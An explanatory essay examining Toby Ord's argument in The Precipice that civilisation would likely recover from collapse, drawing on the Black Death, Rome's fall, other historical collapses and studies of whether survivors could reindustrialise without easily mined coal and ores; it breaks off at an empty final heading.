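# Historical collapse and recovery in Toby Ord's The Precipice

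## What does Ord conclude from past collapses?

Toby Ord is a moral philosopher at Oxford who worked on global health and poverty before turning to threats to humanity as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that humanity gained the power to destroy its own future with the first atomic bomb, and he estimates the total existential risk this century at about one in six. Humanity has already survived plagues, famines and the fall of empires, so Ord has to explain which disasters could end its prospects and which could not, however many people they killed. He bases part of his answer on history.

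### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In the book's second chapter, Ord follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. "Potential" means every future that humanity could still bring about, including those that depend on technology not yet invented. The loss must be permanent, because humanity still has the potential for any future that later generations could recover.

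*The Precipice* divides these catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. After an unrecoverable collapse, people survive, but they lose civilisation and their descendants never regain it. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but is trapped in a terrible form. Ord's example is a totalitarian state that covers the whole world, with surveillance and indoctrination so effective that the few dissidents cannot find one another. Ord still counts a ruined world as unrecoverable if it has only a slight chance of recovery. A definition that covered only extinction would be simpler, but as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will go extinct at some point anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe.

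The definition doesn't set a number of deaths. Ord borrows a comparison from his mentor Derek Parfit to show why. Suppose a nuclear war kills 99% of the world's people, and centuries of dark ages pass before the survivors' descendants rebuild civilisation to its old height. Now suppose a different war kills everyone. The second war kills only 1% more of the population, but it ends a human history that might otherwise have continued for perhaps a million more centuries. The first war would be the worst event in history up to that point, but it would still fall outside the definition because humanity recovers.

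For the same reason, Ord leaves "new dark ages" out of the book, "terrible though they would be". Such a period would be horrific for people living within a few generations of it, but over thousands of years it might look like one of several dark ages. He adds that existential risks also need a different kind of prevention, because nobody can learn by trial and error from a disaster that allows no second chance.

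Ord applies this distinction to nuclear war. He puts the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have escalated to nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between 10 and 50%. He warns that this is not the chance that humanity would have ended, because it must still be multiplied by the chance that such a war would destroy humanity or its civilisation, which he calls "far from certain". He holds this view even though he takes nuclear winter seriously, in which smoke from burning cities could darken the sky for years and starve billions of people, including in countries that took no part in the war.

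### The argument from the plagues

Ord uses "collapse" more narrowly than most writers, who apply it to a severe breakdown of order, a loss of technology or the end of a culture. He means that humanity loses civilisation, at least for a time, and returns to a way of life from before farming, without cities, writing or law. By that standard, he writes, no collapse has ever happened, not even across a single continent.

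His main evidence is the record of great pandemics. The Guardian printed an edited extract from the book on 6 March 2020, under the title *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics*, in which Ord gives these figures:

| Event | Toll where it struck | Share of humanity killed | Ord's caveats and remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian, from 541 | Struck the Byzantine empire; no regional rate given | About 3% in three years | None on the figure |
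| Black Death, from 1347 | 25–50% of Europeans in six years; about a third of Egyptians and Syrians | 5–14% | Records are scant; parts of central Asia, India and China may have suffered too |
| Americas in the century after 1492 | Possibly more than 90%, possibly far less | As many as 10% | Nobody knows the earlier population, or how to separate disease from war and occupation |
| 1918 influenza | About a third of the world's people infected | 3–6% | Very little apparent effect on the world's development |

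Ord relies mainly on the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans. Civilisation in the affected regions faltered and then recovered. The plague changed the relative fortunes of empires and may have altered the course of history, but it did not cause the continent's civilisation to collapse. Ord reasons that if a society can survive losses on that scale, civilisation would probably survive a similar death rate worldwide. In the second chapter he says that a disaster would seemingly have to kill more than 50% of the people in every region to cause a collapse. By that measure, civilisation would probably survive the deaths of three and a half billion of the seven billion people the book counts.

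The 50% figure is less certain than it seems because it comes from the top of the range for Europe. If the true toll was nearer a quarter, the Black Death shows only that a civilisation can survive losing a quarter of its people. Survival at one death rate also does not establish the rate at which civilisation would collapse, which might be 60% or 95%.

Ord's conclusion also relies on applying evidence from regional disasters to a global one. Even on the highest estimate of the death toll, 86% of humanity survived the Black Death, and some of those people lived in places it never reached. A disaster that struck everywhere would leave no unharmed neighbours to trade with or to bring back lost skills. The 1918 influenza reached six continents, but its death rate was roughly an eighth of Europe's during the Black Death. None of Ord's cases was both worldwide and as deadly as the Black Death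 was in Europe, so his claim that civilisation would "likely" survive such a disaster is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

The Americas fit Ord's argument least well. The death toll there may have been far above 50%, but Ord draws his lesson from "the great bubonic plagues" and does not offer the Americas as a case of recovery. The case would be hard to use as evidence for or against his argument, because nobody can tell how the survivors would have recovered if invaders had not arrived with the diseases and stayed.

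Ord's definition of collapse also limits what can be inferred from the Black Death. If European civilisation stayed intact through the plague, that is evidence that civilisation resists collapse but not that it recovers afterwards, so Ord needs other grounds for expecting recovery.

### Rebuilding, and the case of Rome

Ord's reasons for thinking civilisation could recover have more to do with how civilisations began than with how they fell. He says separate groups have built a civilisation from nothing at least seven times, and survivors of a collapse would start with more than any of those groups had. Domesticated crops and animals would still exist. The ruins would be full of refined materials, and reworking old iron takes far less labour than smelting it from ore. Ord thinks coal from abandoned stockpiles and mines would be easier to obtain than coal was in the eighteenth century. Tools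 and written knowledge would remain across the world, along with evidence that civilisation is possible. He grants that depleted resources look like an obstacle, but thinks that on balance rebuilding civilisation would be easier than building it the first time.

Some collapses might still be permanent. Ord's examples are extreme climate change or an engineered pandemic that leaves the planet devastated and the few survivors scattered and foraging for food. Collapse also makes extinction more likely, because the next disaster could more easily kill off a weakened humanity. If the largest surviving group fell below the minimum viable population, the smallest number that can sustain itself, it would die out. Estimates of that number range from hundreds to tens of thousands, depending on where the survivors live, what technology they have and what dangers they face. Ord counts this outcome as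 extinction rather than unrecoverable collapse, and he suspects extinction would usually happen this way.

Ord does not mention Rome in the main text of this passage, but his claim that no continent has ever lost its civilisation implies a view of Rome's fall. By his definition, the end of the western empire would count as a collapse only if cities, writing and law had vanished with it. He also reserves the word "existential" for threats to humanity as a whole, so the term does not cover the end of one state or culture, even if that end is permanent.

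The version of the argument that names Rome is from *What We Owe the Future* (2022) by Will MacAskill, the philosopher who launched the effective altruism movement with Ord. A Happier World, which makes videos about the book, summarises the case. Rome was the first city to pass a million inhabitants. It shrank dramatically in the fifth century, the western empire fell a few decades later, and the city did not exceed its old peak until the 1930s, some 1,400 years on. This example concerns the slow recovery of one city's population.

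The same summary defines collapse as losing the ability to make most industrial and post-industrial technology. A society could lose that ability and keep its cities, writing and laws, so a disaster that counts as a collapse for MacAskill need not count as one for Ord. Both expect humanity to recover, but MacAskill means the return of industry, while Ord means the return of civilisation in a much more basic sense. *A very short history of the collapse of civilizations*, an online essay, draws a gloomier lesson from the slow recovery after Rome's fall, warning that global civilisation could fall much further and be even less able to recover.

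### The argument from 2,000 centuries of survival

Ord also argues from how long humanity has existed. This argument concerns extinction by natural causes, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, and does not depend on what happened after any particular disaster.

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of human extinction were *r* per century, the chance of surviving this long would be (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰⁰. At a risk of 1% per century, that chance is about two in a billion. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below one in 2,000 per century. This limit is approximate, since humanity would have had a 37% chance of surviving this long at exactly one in 2,000, and a 5% chance at three times that rate.

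A great strength of the method is that it covers dangers nobody has discovered yet, since they too could have occurred at any time in the past 200,000 years. It assumes that the risk has not grown. Ord thinks the risk has probably shrunk, because humans lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of those years and now live across many continents, with a wider range of crops and better technology.

Wiblin raised an objection to Ord from anthropics, the study of what observers can infer from the fact that they exist. Imagine thousands of inhabited planets, nearly all of which lose their populations to natural disasters. People on the few remaining planets would see no such disaster in their past and conclude that the risk is tiny. Ord replied that the length of the record is still evidence about the risk. If the risk were high, almost everyone who asked the question would be asking it early in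 their species' history, and it would be very surprising to find oneself 2,000 centuries in. His other interviewer, Arden Koehler, answered that a species might need most of that time to become clever enough to ask. Ord accepted that this complicates matters, and that some theories of anthropics, if true, would challenge parts of his book.

Even if the reply works, humanity's long survival is evidence that nature rarely causes human extinction. It provides almost no evidence about whether civilisation would recover if it were lost, because there were no cities for most of those 2,000 centuries. The plagues are more direct evidence about civilisation, but they don't show what would happen at higher death rates.

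New technology weakens both arguments. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, so humanity's survival over 2,000 centuries doesn't show that the risk from them is low. Ord recognizes that this doesn't show human-made risks are high, and that he needs separate arguments for that. He also allows that some of humanity's resilience may carry over to new risks. People survived ice ages and the warm periods between them, which is mildly encouraging about climate change, but those periods were mostly colder than today or about as warm, not hotter.

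Pandemic risk is partly natural and partly human-made. Ord notes that the human population is now a thousand times larger than it was for most of history, and that crowded livestock, dense cities and fast travel help diseases emerge and spread. Better hygiene, medicine, public health agencies and a population that reaches into very remote places reduce the danger. He cannot say which set of changes matters more, so the old argument that the risk must be tiny no longer holds.

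Engineered diseases worry Ord far more. Evolution favours germs that spread, and they kill their hosts only as far as that helps them spread. Someone designing a weapon could aim to kill as many people as possible, so an engineered disease might kill more than half the people in every region, and the Black Death gives no reason to expect recovery from losses on that scale. The ability to make such weapons is also spreading quickly. Students were using the gene-editing tool CRISPR in science competitions within two years of its first use. The world has been lucky with these weapons in the past, when very few people could have made them. If a hundred times as many people gain that ability, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, "the historical track record tells you very little".

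## How did societies recover after Rome fell and after the Black Death?

When the western Roman empire fell, its political order broke up, trade and production shrank with it, and population then declined. The Black Death killed people much faster but left governments, buildings and farmland in place. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover from the plague, whereas much of western Europe did not regain its Roman-era population until around 1200. Ord argues mainly from plagues, but the slower recovery after Rome deserves at least as much attention.

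### How far the Roman West fell

Since the 1970s many historians have described the end of the western empire as a gradual transformation. They can point out that Latin and Christianity outlived the emperors, the new kingdoms kept some Roman traditions, and the Church thrived. The historian Peter Brown accepts that western Europe was poor in the sixth and seventh centuries, but he takes this as a sign that scholars had overrated the Roman economy, which would mean the West had less to recover. He writes that in the West "there had never been a commercial unity to be destroyed".

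Bryan Ward-Perkins disagrees in *The Fall of Rome*. He argues that whole industries and trading networks vanished, leaving an economy that was much simpler, not just smaller. His most striking evidence is cheap household goods. In Roman times even peasants could own decent pottery, but potters in Britain stopped using the wheel early in the fifth century and did not use it again for almost 300 years. An East Anglian ruler buried at Sutton Hoo in the early seventh century had superb gold jewellery, but also a plain wheel-made bottle, almost certainly imported, that would have been ordinary in a Roman peasant's house. Fashion can hardly explain the loss of such a useful tool. Ward-Perkins supposes that too few customers remained to keep a specialist potter in business, though he admits this is hard to believe.

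By his account, southern Britain's economy became less complex than it had been before the Roman conquest of AD 43, when the region had silver coins, regional potteries, Gaulish wine and coastal trading settlements. Archaeologists cannot reliably find any of these from the fifth and sixth centuries. Around 700, a pottery industry began at Ipswich, silver coins returned, and trading towns grew at London and Southampton. After three centuries, Britain's economy was only as complex as it had been in the Iron Age.

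Britain was the worst case. Around the western Mediterranean, some trade, towns and coinage persisted throughout, although Ward-Perkins thinks the decline there may have been just as large, since it started from a higher level.

In *Rome*, part of a series on his history blog ACOUP, the ancient historian Bret Devereaux sides with Ward-Perkins on the economy. One pottery centre in southern France had sold tableware as far away as Scotland and Libya, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's picture of a primitive economy. Animal bones, a rough guide to how much meat people ate, became scarce in Italy between 450 and 650. Cattle also shrank, from about 120 cm tall in Roman times to 112 cm in the early Middle Ages. A field survey near Rome found that the number of rural sites fell by three quarters. This probably overstates the loss of people, because families with wooden houses and few pots leave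 less for archaeologists to find.

The eastern half of the empire kept its government, and its trade held up for longer. The number of shipwrecks in the eastern Mediterranean, a rough indicator of how many ships were sailing, fell modestly in the fourth and fifth centuries and recovered in the sixth. It fell more sharply after 650, by which time the empire had lost Egypt and Syria.

The table shows how long different things took to return. The first two rows come from Ward-Perkins. The others are the historian Bruce Frier's estimates of when each region regained its AD 164 population, as reproduced by ACOUP.

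| What returned | Where | When |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel-made pottery | Britain | Almost 300 years after it vanished |
| Silver coins, trading towns and imported pots | Southern Britain | About 700 |
| Population | Danube region | About 1100 |
| Population | Gaul, Germany and Iberia | About 1200 |
| Population | Italy | About 1250 |
| Population | Greece | About 1650 |
| Population | Egypt | About 1850 |
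| Population | Anatolia and Syria | About 1875 |

The eastern regions had been more crowded and more urban to begin with, and the great cities of the medieval Islamic world, such as Baghdad, lay further east. The late eastern dates therefore do not mean that Rome's fall hurt the East more. The Black Death also pushed many western regions back below their Roman population, and they had to catch up again.

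Devereaux argues that recovery took so long because the economy could no longer feed as many people. Under the empire, farmers could sell to distant markets, so they specialised in whatever grew best locally and spent the proceeds on draft animals and manure. When trade became unreliable, they went back to growing a bit of everything for safety, and each farm produced less, even though farming technology had not declined. Population stayed low for centuries because people first had to rebuild the institutions that had supported the old prosperity.

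### Why Europe's states survived the plague

The Black Death left most of those institutions in place. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) describes the plague as a comparatively pure population shock, because it killed people but left equipment, buildings, livestock and land intact. The paper puts average mortality across 274 localities at about 40%, towards the upper end of Ord's range for Europe.

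The deaths also fell more or less at random. A city's death rate did not correlate with its size, density or access to trade, and the countryside suffered as badly as the towns. This probably helps explain why knowledge survived. If four in ten people die at random, a town still has most of its masons, clerks and priests, and few crafts lose everyone who knows the work. Governments also kept functioning. England passed a law to hold down wages in 1349, and France followed in 1351. The Hundred Years War paused, but serious campaigning resumed in 1355. In the longer run, Europe gained universities and produced more books per person than before.

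Although states survived the Black Death, Christians blamed Jews for the plague and killed or expelled about half of the Jewish communities in at least 363 European cities.

*Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) found that cities regained their earlier populations within two centuries of the Black Death on average, but Barcelona needed about five years, Venice needed 25, and Winchester never recovered. Cities refilled mainly because people moved in from elsewhere, since urban deaths usually exceeded births until the nineteenth century. The countryside lost people as a result. More than 1,300 English villages disappeared between 1350 and 1500, and England's population fell from about five million in 1300 to about three million in 1500.

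For the survivors, the effect on wages depended on where they lived. Jedwab and colleagues compare several economies:

- **England:** Real wages, meaning wages adjusted for prices, fell by about 20% in the first two years. They then rose until the middle of the fifteenth century, though output per person rose less.
- **Northern Italy:** Wages and output per person both rose, then began to fall in the sixteenth century and kept falling until the nineteenth.
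- **Spain:** Output per person fell. Spain had plenty of land and few workers even before the plague, so losing people shrank its markets without freeing much useful land.
- **Egypt:** Wages in Cairo fell. Farming relied on irrigation, and too few people remained to maintain the canals.

Even the English gains may be smaller than they look. The historian John Hatcher doubts that a typical farm labourer could find work for 250 days a year at the wages on record.

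Egypt is the most worrying of these cases for a modern society. Europe's rain-fed fields could lie empty for a generation and still be usable, but Egypt's canals needed constant upkeep, and deaths alone were enough to let them fall into disrepair. Floods followed, and some ruined farmers turned to banditry, which made repairs even harder. Power grids and water systems also need a great deal of upkeep, so a modern society could not count on its infrastructure outlasting its workers the way medieval Europe's did.

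### Where the states never came back

Around 1200 BC, the kingdoms and empires that traded across the eastern Mediterranean began to fall apart. Davies (2024), in *From Regions to the World*, describes political chaos, migrations, invasions and the breakdown of the trade system that had connected these states. The Mycenaean kingdoms of Greece never returned. About a millennium later, however, Rome was building an empire around the Mediterranean, and that empire would hold some 60 to 70 million people. The region had more than recovered its population and political organisation, though under different rulers.

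Cahokia, near the Mississippi, had no such successor. Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, calls it the first true city in what is now the United States. It had 10,000 to 15,000 people at its height, around 1050 to 1100, and nearly 200 earthen mounds. Once people started to leave, the population halved within fifty years. A little over a century later, the site was empty, as was a region stretching hundreds of kilometres to the south-east. Much of the wider Mississippian culture lived on in other communities, but nobody rebuilt the city.

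After 1492, European diseases and conquest destroyed indigenous states across the Americas. Some societies fell to smallpox and measles before any European reached them. The Americas now have large populations and advanced technology, but settlers brought much of both. The Inca state never returned, although around ten million people still speak its language, Quechua.

Middleton (2017), in *Introducing Collapse*, criticises news stories for presenting slow, complicated changes as sudden apocalypses. His main example is the Classic Maya, whose cities supposedly vanished because of drought. The scientific paper behind one such story described a process lasting two centuries, long enough for people to move and change how they lived. Archaeologists can therefore infer from a deserted city that its political and economic system failed, but not that most of its inhabitants died.

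### Did ordinary people gain from collapse?

Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, thinks many people had good reason to leave. One mound at Cahokia holds 272 burials, many of them human sacrifices. He argues that early states were mostly systems for extracting food and labour by force, and that historians mourn them because palaces and written records reflect the lives of the rich. About 90% of people in the Roman empire were rural farmers, and their houses left few traces. When Egypt's Old Kingdom collapsed around 2181 BC, noble writers lamented that the poor now owned tombs and beds. Archaeology suggests that ordinary people's graves did become richer.

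His modern example is Somalia, whose central government fell in 1991. A decade later, infant mortality had dropped by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%. Most measures of development had improved, even relative to neighbouring countries, but school enrolment and adult literacy had worsened.

Skeletons now offer some support for Kemp in the Roman case. An early graph of thigh-bone lengths seemed to show people growing taller under the empire and much shorter after it fell. In a note added after publication, ACOUP reports that a larger 2019 study by Willem Jongman and two colleagues found the reverse. Health, as measured from bones, worsened as the Roman population grew and improved as it shrank, even though diets seemed to improve and then worsen. Jongman and his colleagues blame disease, which spread more easily in a crowded, well-connected empire.

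Those bones may not represent the whole population. Wealthy Romans tended to cremate their dead, while people before and after them buried theirs, so the Roman sample may lack the best-fed people. The study dismisses this problem, but Devereaux thinks it could undermine the entire dataset. Taller skeletons also can't show how many people died before conditions improved. The bones are a reason to doubt that everyone became worse off, but they don't show that most people gained.

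Kemp's argument also implies that a slow recovery may not be evidence that people were unable to rebuild. If people left Cahokia because they disliked being ruled, they may not have wanted to rebuild it. Although Kemp takes a positive view of some past collapses, he expects a modern one to be far grimmer, partly because so many people now live in cities, which past collapses tended to hit hardest.

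### Thirty thousand years of downturns

Famous cases may be unusual, so a broader sample would help. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) provides one, using radiocarbon dates. More people leave more charcoal, bone and other datable material, so the number of dates from each period gives a rough index of population. The study fitted a curve of expected growth for each of 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics and across 30,000 years, and found 154 downturns, or periods when the index fell clearly below the curve.

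The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 29 lasted more than 500. In about a third of them the index fell by more than half. To measure recovery, the team used the index at the start of a downturn (*b*), at its lowest point (*x*) and at the end (*e*):

resilience = 2|*b* − *x*| / (|*b* − *x*| + |*b* − *e*|) − 1

A full return to the starting level scores 1, and no recovery scores 0. If a population index of 100 fell to 50 and climbed back to 90, it would score about 0.67, close to the median of 0.64. In 86% of downturns, the index was still below its starting level at the end, because a downturn "ends" when the index rejoins the range the growth model allows. Another downturn often began before the recovery was complete.

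The main finding is that populations with more frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered more of what they lost. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than other groups. Riris and colleagues speculate that repeated crises taught people about their land and strengthened the networks they used to share knowledge.

The study's measure of frequency is flawed. It divides each downturn's place in the region's sequence, such as third or fourth, by that downturn's length. A short downturn therefore counts as "frequent" even if the one before it came a thousand years earlier. Short downturns also have less time to become deep, so some of the correlation may come from the formula rather than from anything people learned.

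The researcher Florian Jehn points out that, if the finding is right, modern civilisation might recover from collapse more slowly because it has little experience of doing so. But the study covers regional populations, mostly in prehistory, and cannot show whether a lost state or technology came back.

### From one region to the whole world

Nearly every recovery described so far had help from outside. Migrants refilled plague-stricken cities, and potters on the Continent kept using the wheel after it fell out of use in Britain. Davies draws on the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, who argues that neighbours often move into a collapsing society and restore some of its complexity, as the Arabs did in the Middle East after the crises of the sixth century. Rome, Parthia, Han China and the Kushan empire all fell into crisis around the third century, but their economies were separate enough that one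 failure did not bring down the rest.

A worldwide collapse would remove that help. *A very short history of the collapse of civilizations* makes the same point about more recent disasters, noting that the wider world economy absorbed the shock of Europe's devastation in the Second World War and of the Soviet bloc's fall. The world's population would have to regrow through births rather than migration. After the Black Death, England took much longer to regrow this way than Barcelona took to attract newcomers.

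Past survivors also knew how to feed themselves. Jehn estimates that 50–80% of people in pre-industrial societies worked in agriculture, so a peasant who lost access to markets could fall back on subsistence farming. Today, by contrast, more than half of humanity lives in cities. None of these cases comes close to a 90% loss of the world's population. Some towns lost nearly that share of their people, such as Trento, where the Black Death killed about 80%, but people survived in the surrounding areas.

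Davies concludes that after a severe global collapse civilisation "would almost certainly revive", but that a technologically advanced one almost certainly would not. He thinks, though, that global integration makes such a collapse less likely, because a richer world can respond to more kinds of trouble. Like Ord, he expects cities and states to return, but the two disagree about industry. If Davies is right, the collapse would still be unrecoverable, because humanity would never regain an advanced civilisation.

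The most hopeful difference today is that knowledge is much harder to lose. Before printing, a few scribes did most of the writing, and most people could not read until the nineteenth or twentieth century. Books and literate people are now spread across the world, which is one of Ord's reasons for expecting survivors to rebuild. Jehn adds that inventions are often delayed because nobody has thought of them, rather than because the technology is lacking. Europeans could have built wheelbarrows long before they did, and survivors who had seen one would already have the idea.

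Britain's loss of the potter's wheel shows the limits of this reply. The wheel was simple, and people across the Channel still used it, but according to Ward-Perkins, British potters had too few customers to make it worthwhile. Similarly, a library could preserve the design of a steam engine without supplying the buyers, specialist workers or fuel that would make one worth building. But Britain got the wheel back, so this example is better evidence for a long delay than for a permanent loss. Davies's case for permanence rests instead on the claim that industrial society has already used up the fuels and ores that were easy to reach.

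## Could survivors rebuild now that the easy coal and ores are gone?

Industry began once, in eighteenth-century Britain, with the help of shallow coal and easily worked ores. Miners have since dug up many of the best deposits and now work deeper seams and poorer ores, using machines that only an industrial society can build. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have neither the easy deposits nor those machines, so they might rebuild cities and states but not industry.

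### An argument from the 1950s

The astronomer Fred Hoyle made the best-known version of this objection in *Of Men and Galaxies* (1964; reprinted in Today in Science History's *One-Shot Quotes*). He argued that no species could climb back to high technology once coal, oil and high-grade ores were gone. "This is a one-shot affair," he wrote, and he thought the same was true of other planets.

Harrison Brown's *The Challenge of Man's Future* (1954) made the case ten years earlier, in more detail. Brown, a geochemist, noted that early miners found copper crystals and pieces of coal lying on the ground and reached oil by shallow drilling. Their successors dig huge caverns and drill thousands of feet, using techniques that nobody could have developed without the easy resources. If machine civilisation stopped, Brown wrote, "it will probably never again come into existence". He expected later generations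 to live much as Europeans did in the early eighteenth century, with wood and water power for energy and almost no metal.

Coal was important partly because each use of it made the next one easier. *Wood to Coal* describes how ironmakers replaced charcoal with coke, a purified form of coal, and how Boulton and Watt's factory near Birmingham built almost 500 steam engines. Some of these pumped water out of mines, which let miners reach more coal.

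Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding the modern world from scratch, doubts that survivors could skip this stage. Early steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. In a 2015 essay excerpted in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), he asks whether people without easily mined coal would ever get to test such engines, and whether they could make an internal combustion engine without practising on simpler ones first.

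Ord spends little time on the problem. He implies in *The Precipice* that he has found no evidence that shortages of fossil fuels, phosphorus, topsoil, fresh water or metals threaten humanity's long-term potential. But survivors with hand tools would have fewer options than an industrial society for replacing whatever runs short. For them, Ord relies on his points about old iron and abandoned coal mines.

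MacAskill worries more than Ord about the loss of fossil fuels. In a note to *What We Owe the Future*, he puts the chance of recovering from a severe collapse at 95% or more with today's resources, but below 90% if people use up easily accessible fossil fuels. On those figures, losing the fuels would at least double the chance of never recovering. MacAskill (2022) recommended Dartnell's essay on Twitter but regretted its conclusion that reindustrialising without fossil fuels would be difficult.

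### Coal and scrap metal

Hoyle and Brown were writing about a world without coal, but coal hasn't run out yet. Luisa Rodriguez, who researched recovery with funding from the Forethought Foundation, gives the example of North Antelope Rochelle in Wyoming, the world's largest coal mine. In 2018 it produced about 100 million tons, double Britain's output in 1850. It is a surface mine, so people could reach some of the coal without particularly advanced technology.

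Goldenberg (2014) reported in *The real story of US coal* that the mine held about three billion tonnes of coal, which its owner could dig up in 25 or 30 years. More coal lies nearby, but the beds slope downwards, so miners have to move more and more rock for each tonne (Global Energy Monitor, *Powder River Basin*). The 2018 output also depended on enormous shovels and trucks. Survivors could manage with much less coal, since three billion tonnes would have supplied Britain for 60 years at its 1850 rate. But they would need to live near a deposit like this one, and the collapse would have to come before modern miners had emptied it.

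MacAskill has therefore proposed buying a coal mine to keep the coal in the ground. *Should we buy coal mines?* examines whether anyone could do this in the United States or Australia.

Scrap is a better answer to the loss of rich ores. In predicting a world with almost no metal, Brown seems to overlook the metal in the ruins. Rodriguez cites a machinist who built an entire metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Survivors could also salvage parts that took a long time to invent, such as precise metal screws. These took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but survivors could use a single salvaged screw to cut many more.

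But the machinist lived in an industrial society that supplied his food and much of his knowledge. Scrap also rusts, and survivors would have to gather it from a wide area. Some iron and steel objects might last thousands of years, but many would not, so scrap would be most useful to people who began rebuilding within a few generations.

### Charcoal, water and wind

Industry needs fuel for heat as well as for motion. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Could post-apocalyptic humans reboot civilization*, Dartnell points out that making most industrial materials requires high temperatures. Mirrors that concentrate sunlight can produce steam, but according to another passage, in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, they cannot easily reach the heat of a blast furnace and work well only in some climates. Dartnell concludes that survivors would have to burn something, though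 not necessarily a fossil fuel.

Charcoal is the obvious substitute for coal. Brazil still smelts some of its iron with it, and *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (Lall, 2015) presents the country as the answer to Dartnell's question. Rodriguez adds that charcoal burns hotter than coal, pollutes less and is renewable. Baking wood in a sealed container also gives off vapours that people can condense into methanol, turpentine and pitch. But trees grow slowly and compete with crops for land, so a charcoal economy might be able to make iron, but not cheaply.

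Water could power machinery, as it did in early factories. Econlib quotes the nineteenth-century economist Francis Wayland, who observed that good sites were often far from ports, droughts left workers idle, and floods were a danger. Electricity would help with the distance from ports, because cables can carry power away from the river. Unlike the first mill owners, survivors would know this was possible.

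The amount of energy is a bigger problem. Rodriguez reports that researchers fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year. That would cover one European's total energy use of about 40,000, but only about half of one American's. Survivors could reindustrialise at a much lower standard of living. Advanced Science News' *Would a fossil fuel free industrial revolution have been possible* argues that electricity and artificial fertiliser would probably have appeared without fossil fuels, but later and in a world with fewer people.

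A reader of Rodriguez's draft pointed out how a delay could become permanent. If energy is expensive, output may grow no faster than population, and each improvement would feed more people without making anyone richer. Hoyle's conclusion could then be right even if some coal remains. But every region would have to be stuck this way, because one region with good rivers, forests and leftover coal could restart industry for the rest.

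### Fertiliser, books and lost skills

An industrial society needs farmers who can feed people in other jobs. Rodriguez thinks survivors could regain the productivity of Britain's agricultural revolution, when one farm worker could support five other people. Manure would supply nitrogen and wood ash would supply potassium, but phosphorus is harder to get because so much washes off fields. Crushed bones can supply it on a small scale, and treating them with sulphuric acid makes the phosphorus easier for plants to absorb. Making the acid requires sulphur, though, and people have already mined most of the accessible volcanic sulphur. Extracting it from pyrite requires more chemistry.

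Rodriguez replies that enough phosphorus remains for several centuries. That estimate is more reassuring for a society with modern mines and ships than for one without them. A phosphorus shortage seems more likely to limit how many workers could leave farming than to prevent recovery by itself.

Survivors could look up chemistry and many other things in libraries. The world has 2.6 million libraries, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. Rodriguez also counts some 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and suggests that books in dry places could last for centuries. But many of those 80,000 libraries may be in the wetter parts of their countries.

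In *The Precipice*, Ord describes an early plan to preserve knowledge for survivors. After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked his chief librarian about microfilming the most important books and burying about ten copies in different places. The librarian drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes. They dropped it, partly because they feared causing a panic and partly because they expected libraries in smaller university towns to survive anyway.

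Even good libraries might not preserve practical skill. People on the Torres Islands in Vanuatu forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations. Europeans mostly stopped making concrete for well over a thousand years, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing. Rodriguez replies that modern people have books and the Romans did not. But medieval scribes copied a Roman book, by the architect Vitruvius, that explains how to make concrete with volcanic ash.

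Small populations also lose skills faster. Rodriguez draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who compares learning to photocopying. Most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher. In a large group, a few pupils do better and make up for this, but a small group may have no such pupils. Printed instructions would slow the loss, but someone learning metalwork from a manual would still have to rediscover much by trial and error.

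### Would the survivors die out?

Recovery also requires somebody to be left. Rodriguez's first study asks whether a collapse would lead to human extinction within about a generation. By collapse, she means that nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power and government, fail together for more than six months. She considers three cases:

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
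|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Infrastructure and climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. In the milder cases, leftover supplies would keep people alive for between a year and a decade while they learned to farm, fish or forage. Many would find this hard. Over 100 men on the Franklin expedition, for example, died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit. But the world already has one to two billion subsistence farmers, and she thinks at least a tenth of those still alive could carry on.

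To show how much would have to go wrong, she imagines eight million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000 and gives each group a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000.

Almost all of that reassurance comes from assuming that the groups survive or fail independently. If they all survived or failed together, the chance of extinction would be 99%. Even a 10% chance of a single shock that kills every group makes extinction about 300 times more likely than in the original calculation. Dividing the same people into 80 groups of 100,000, each still 99% likely to fail, raises the chance of extinction to 45%, because there are fewer separate chances of survival.

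Rodriguez acknowledges that extinction would be more likely if the same dangers threatened many groups of survivors at once, but thinks most dangers would be local. A contaminated river would not harm people on another continent, and even a nuclear winter would cool the southern hemisphere much less than the northern. This argument is good for droughts and storms, but weaker for an engineered disease that travels with the survivors or a climate shock severe enough to ruin farming everywhere.

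### How long would recovery take?

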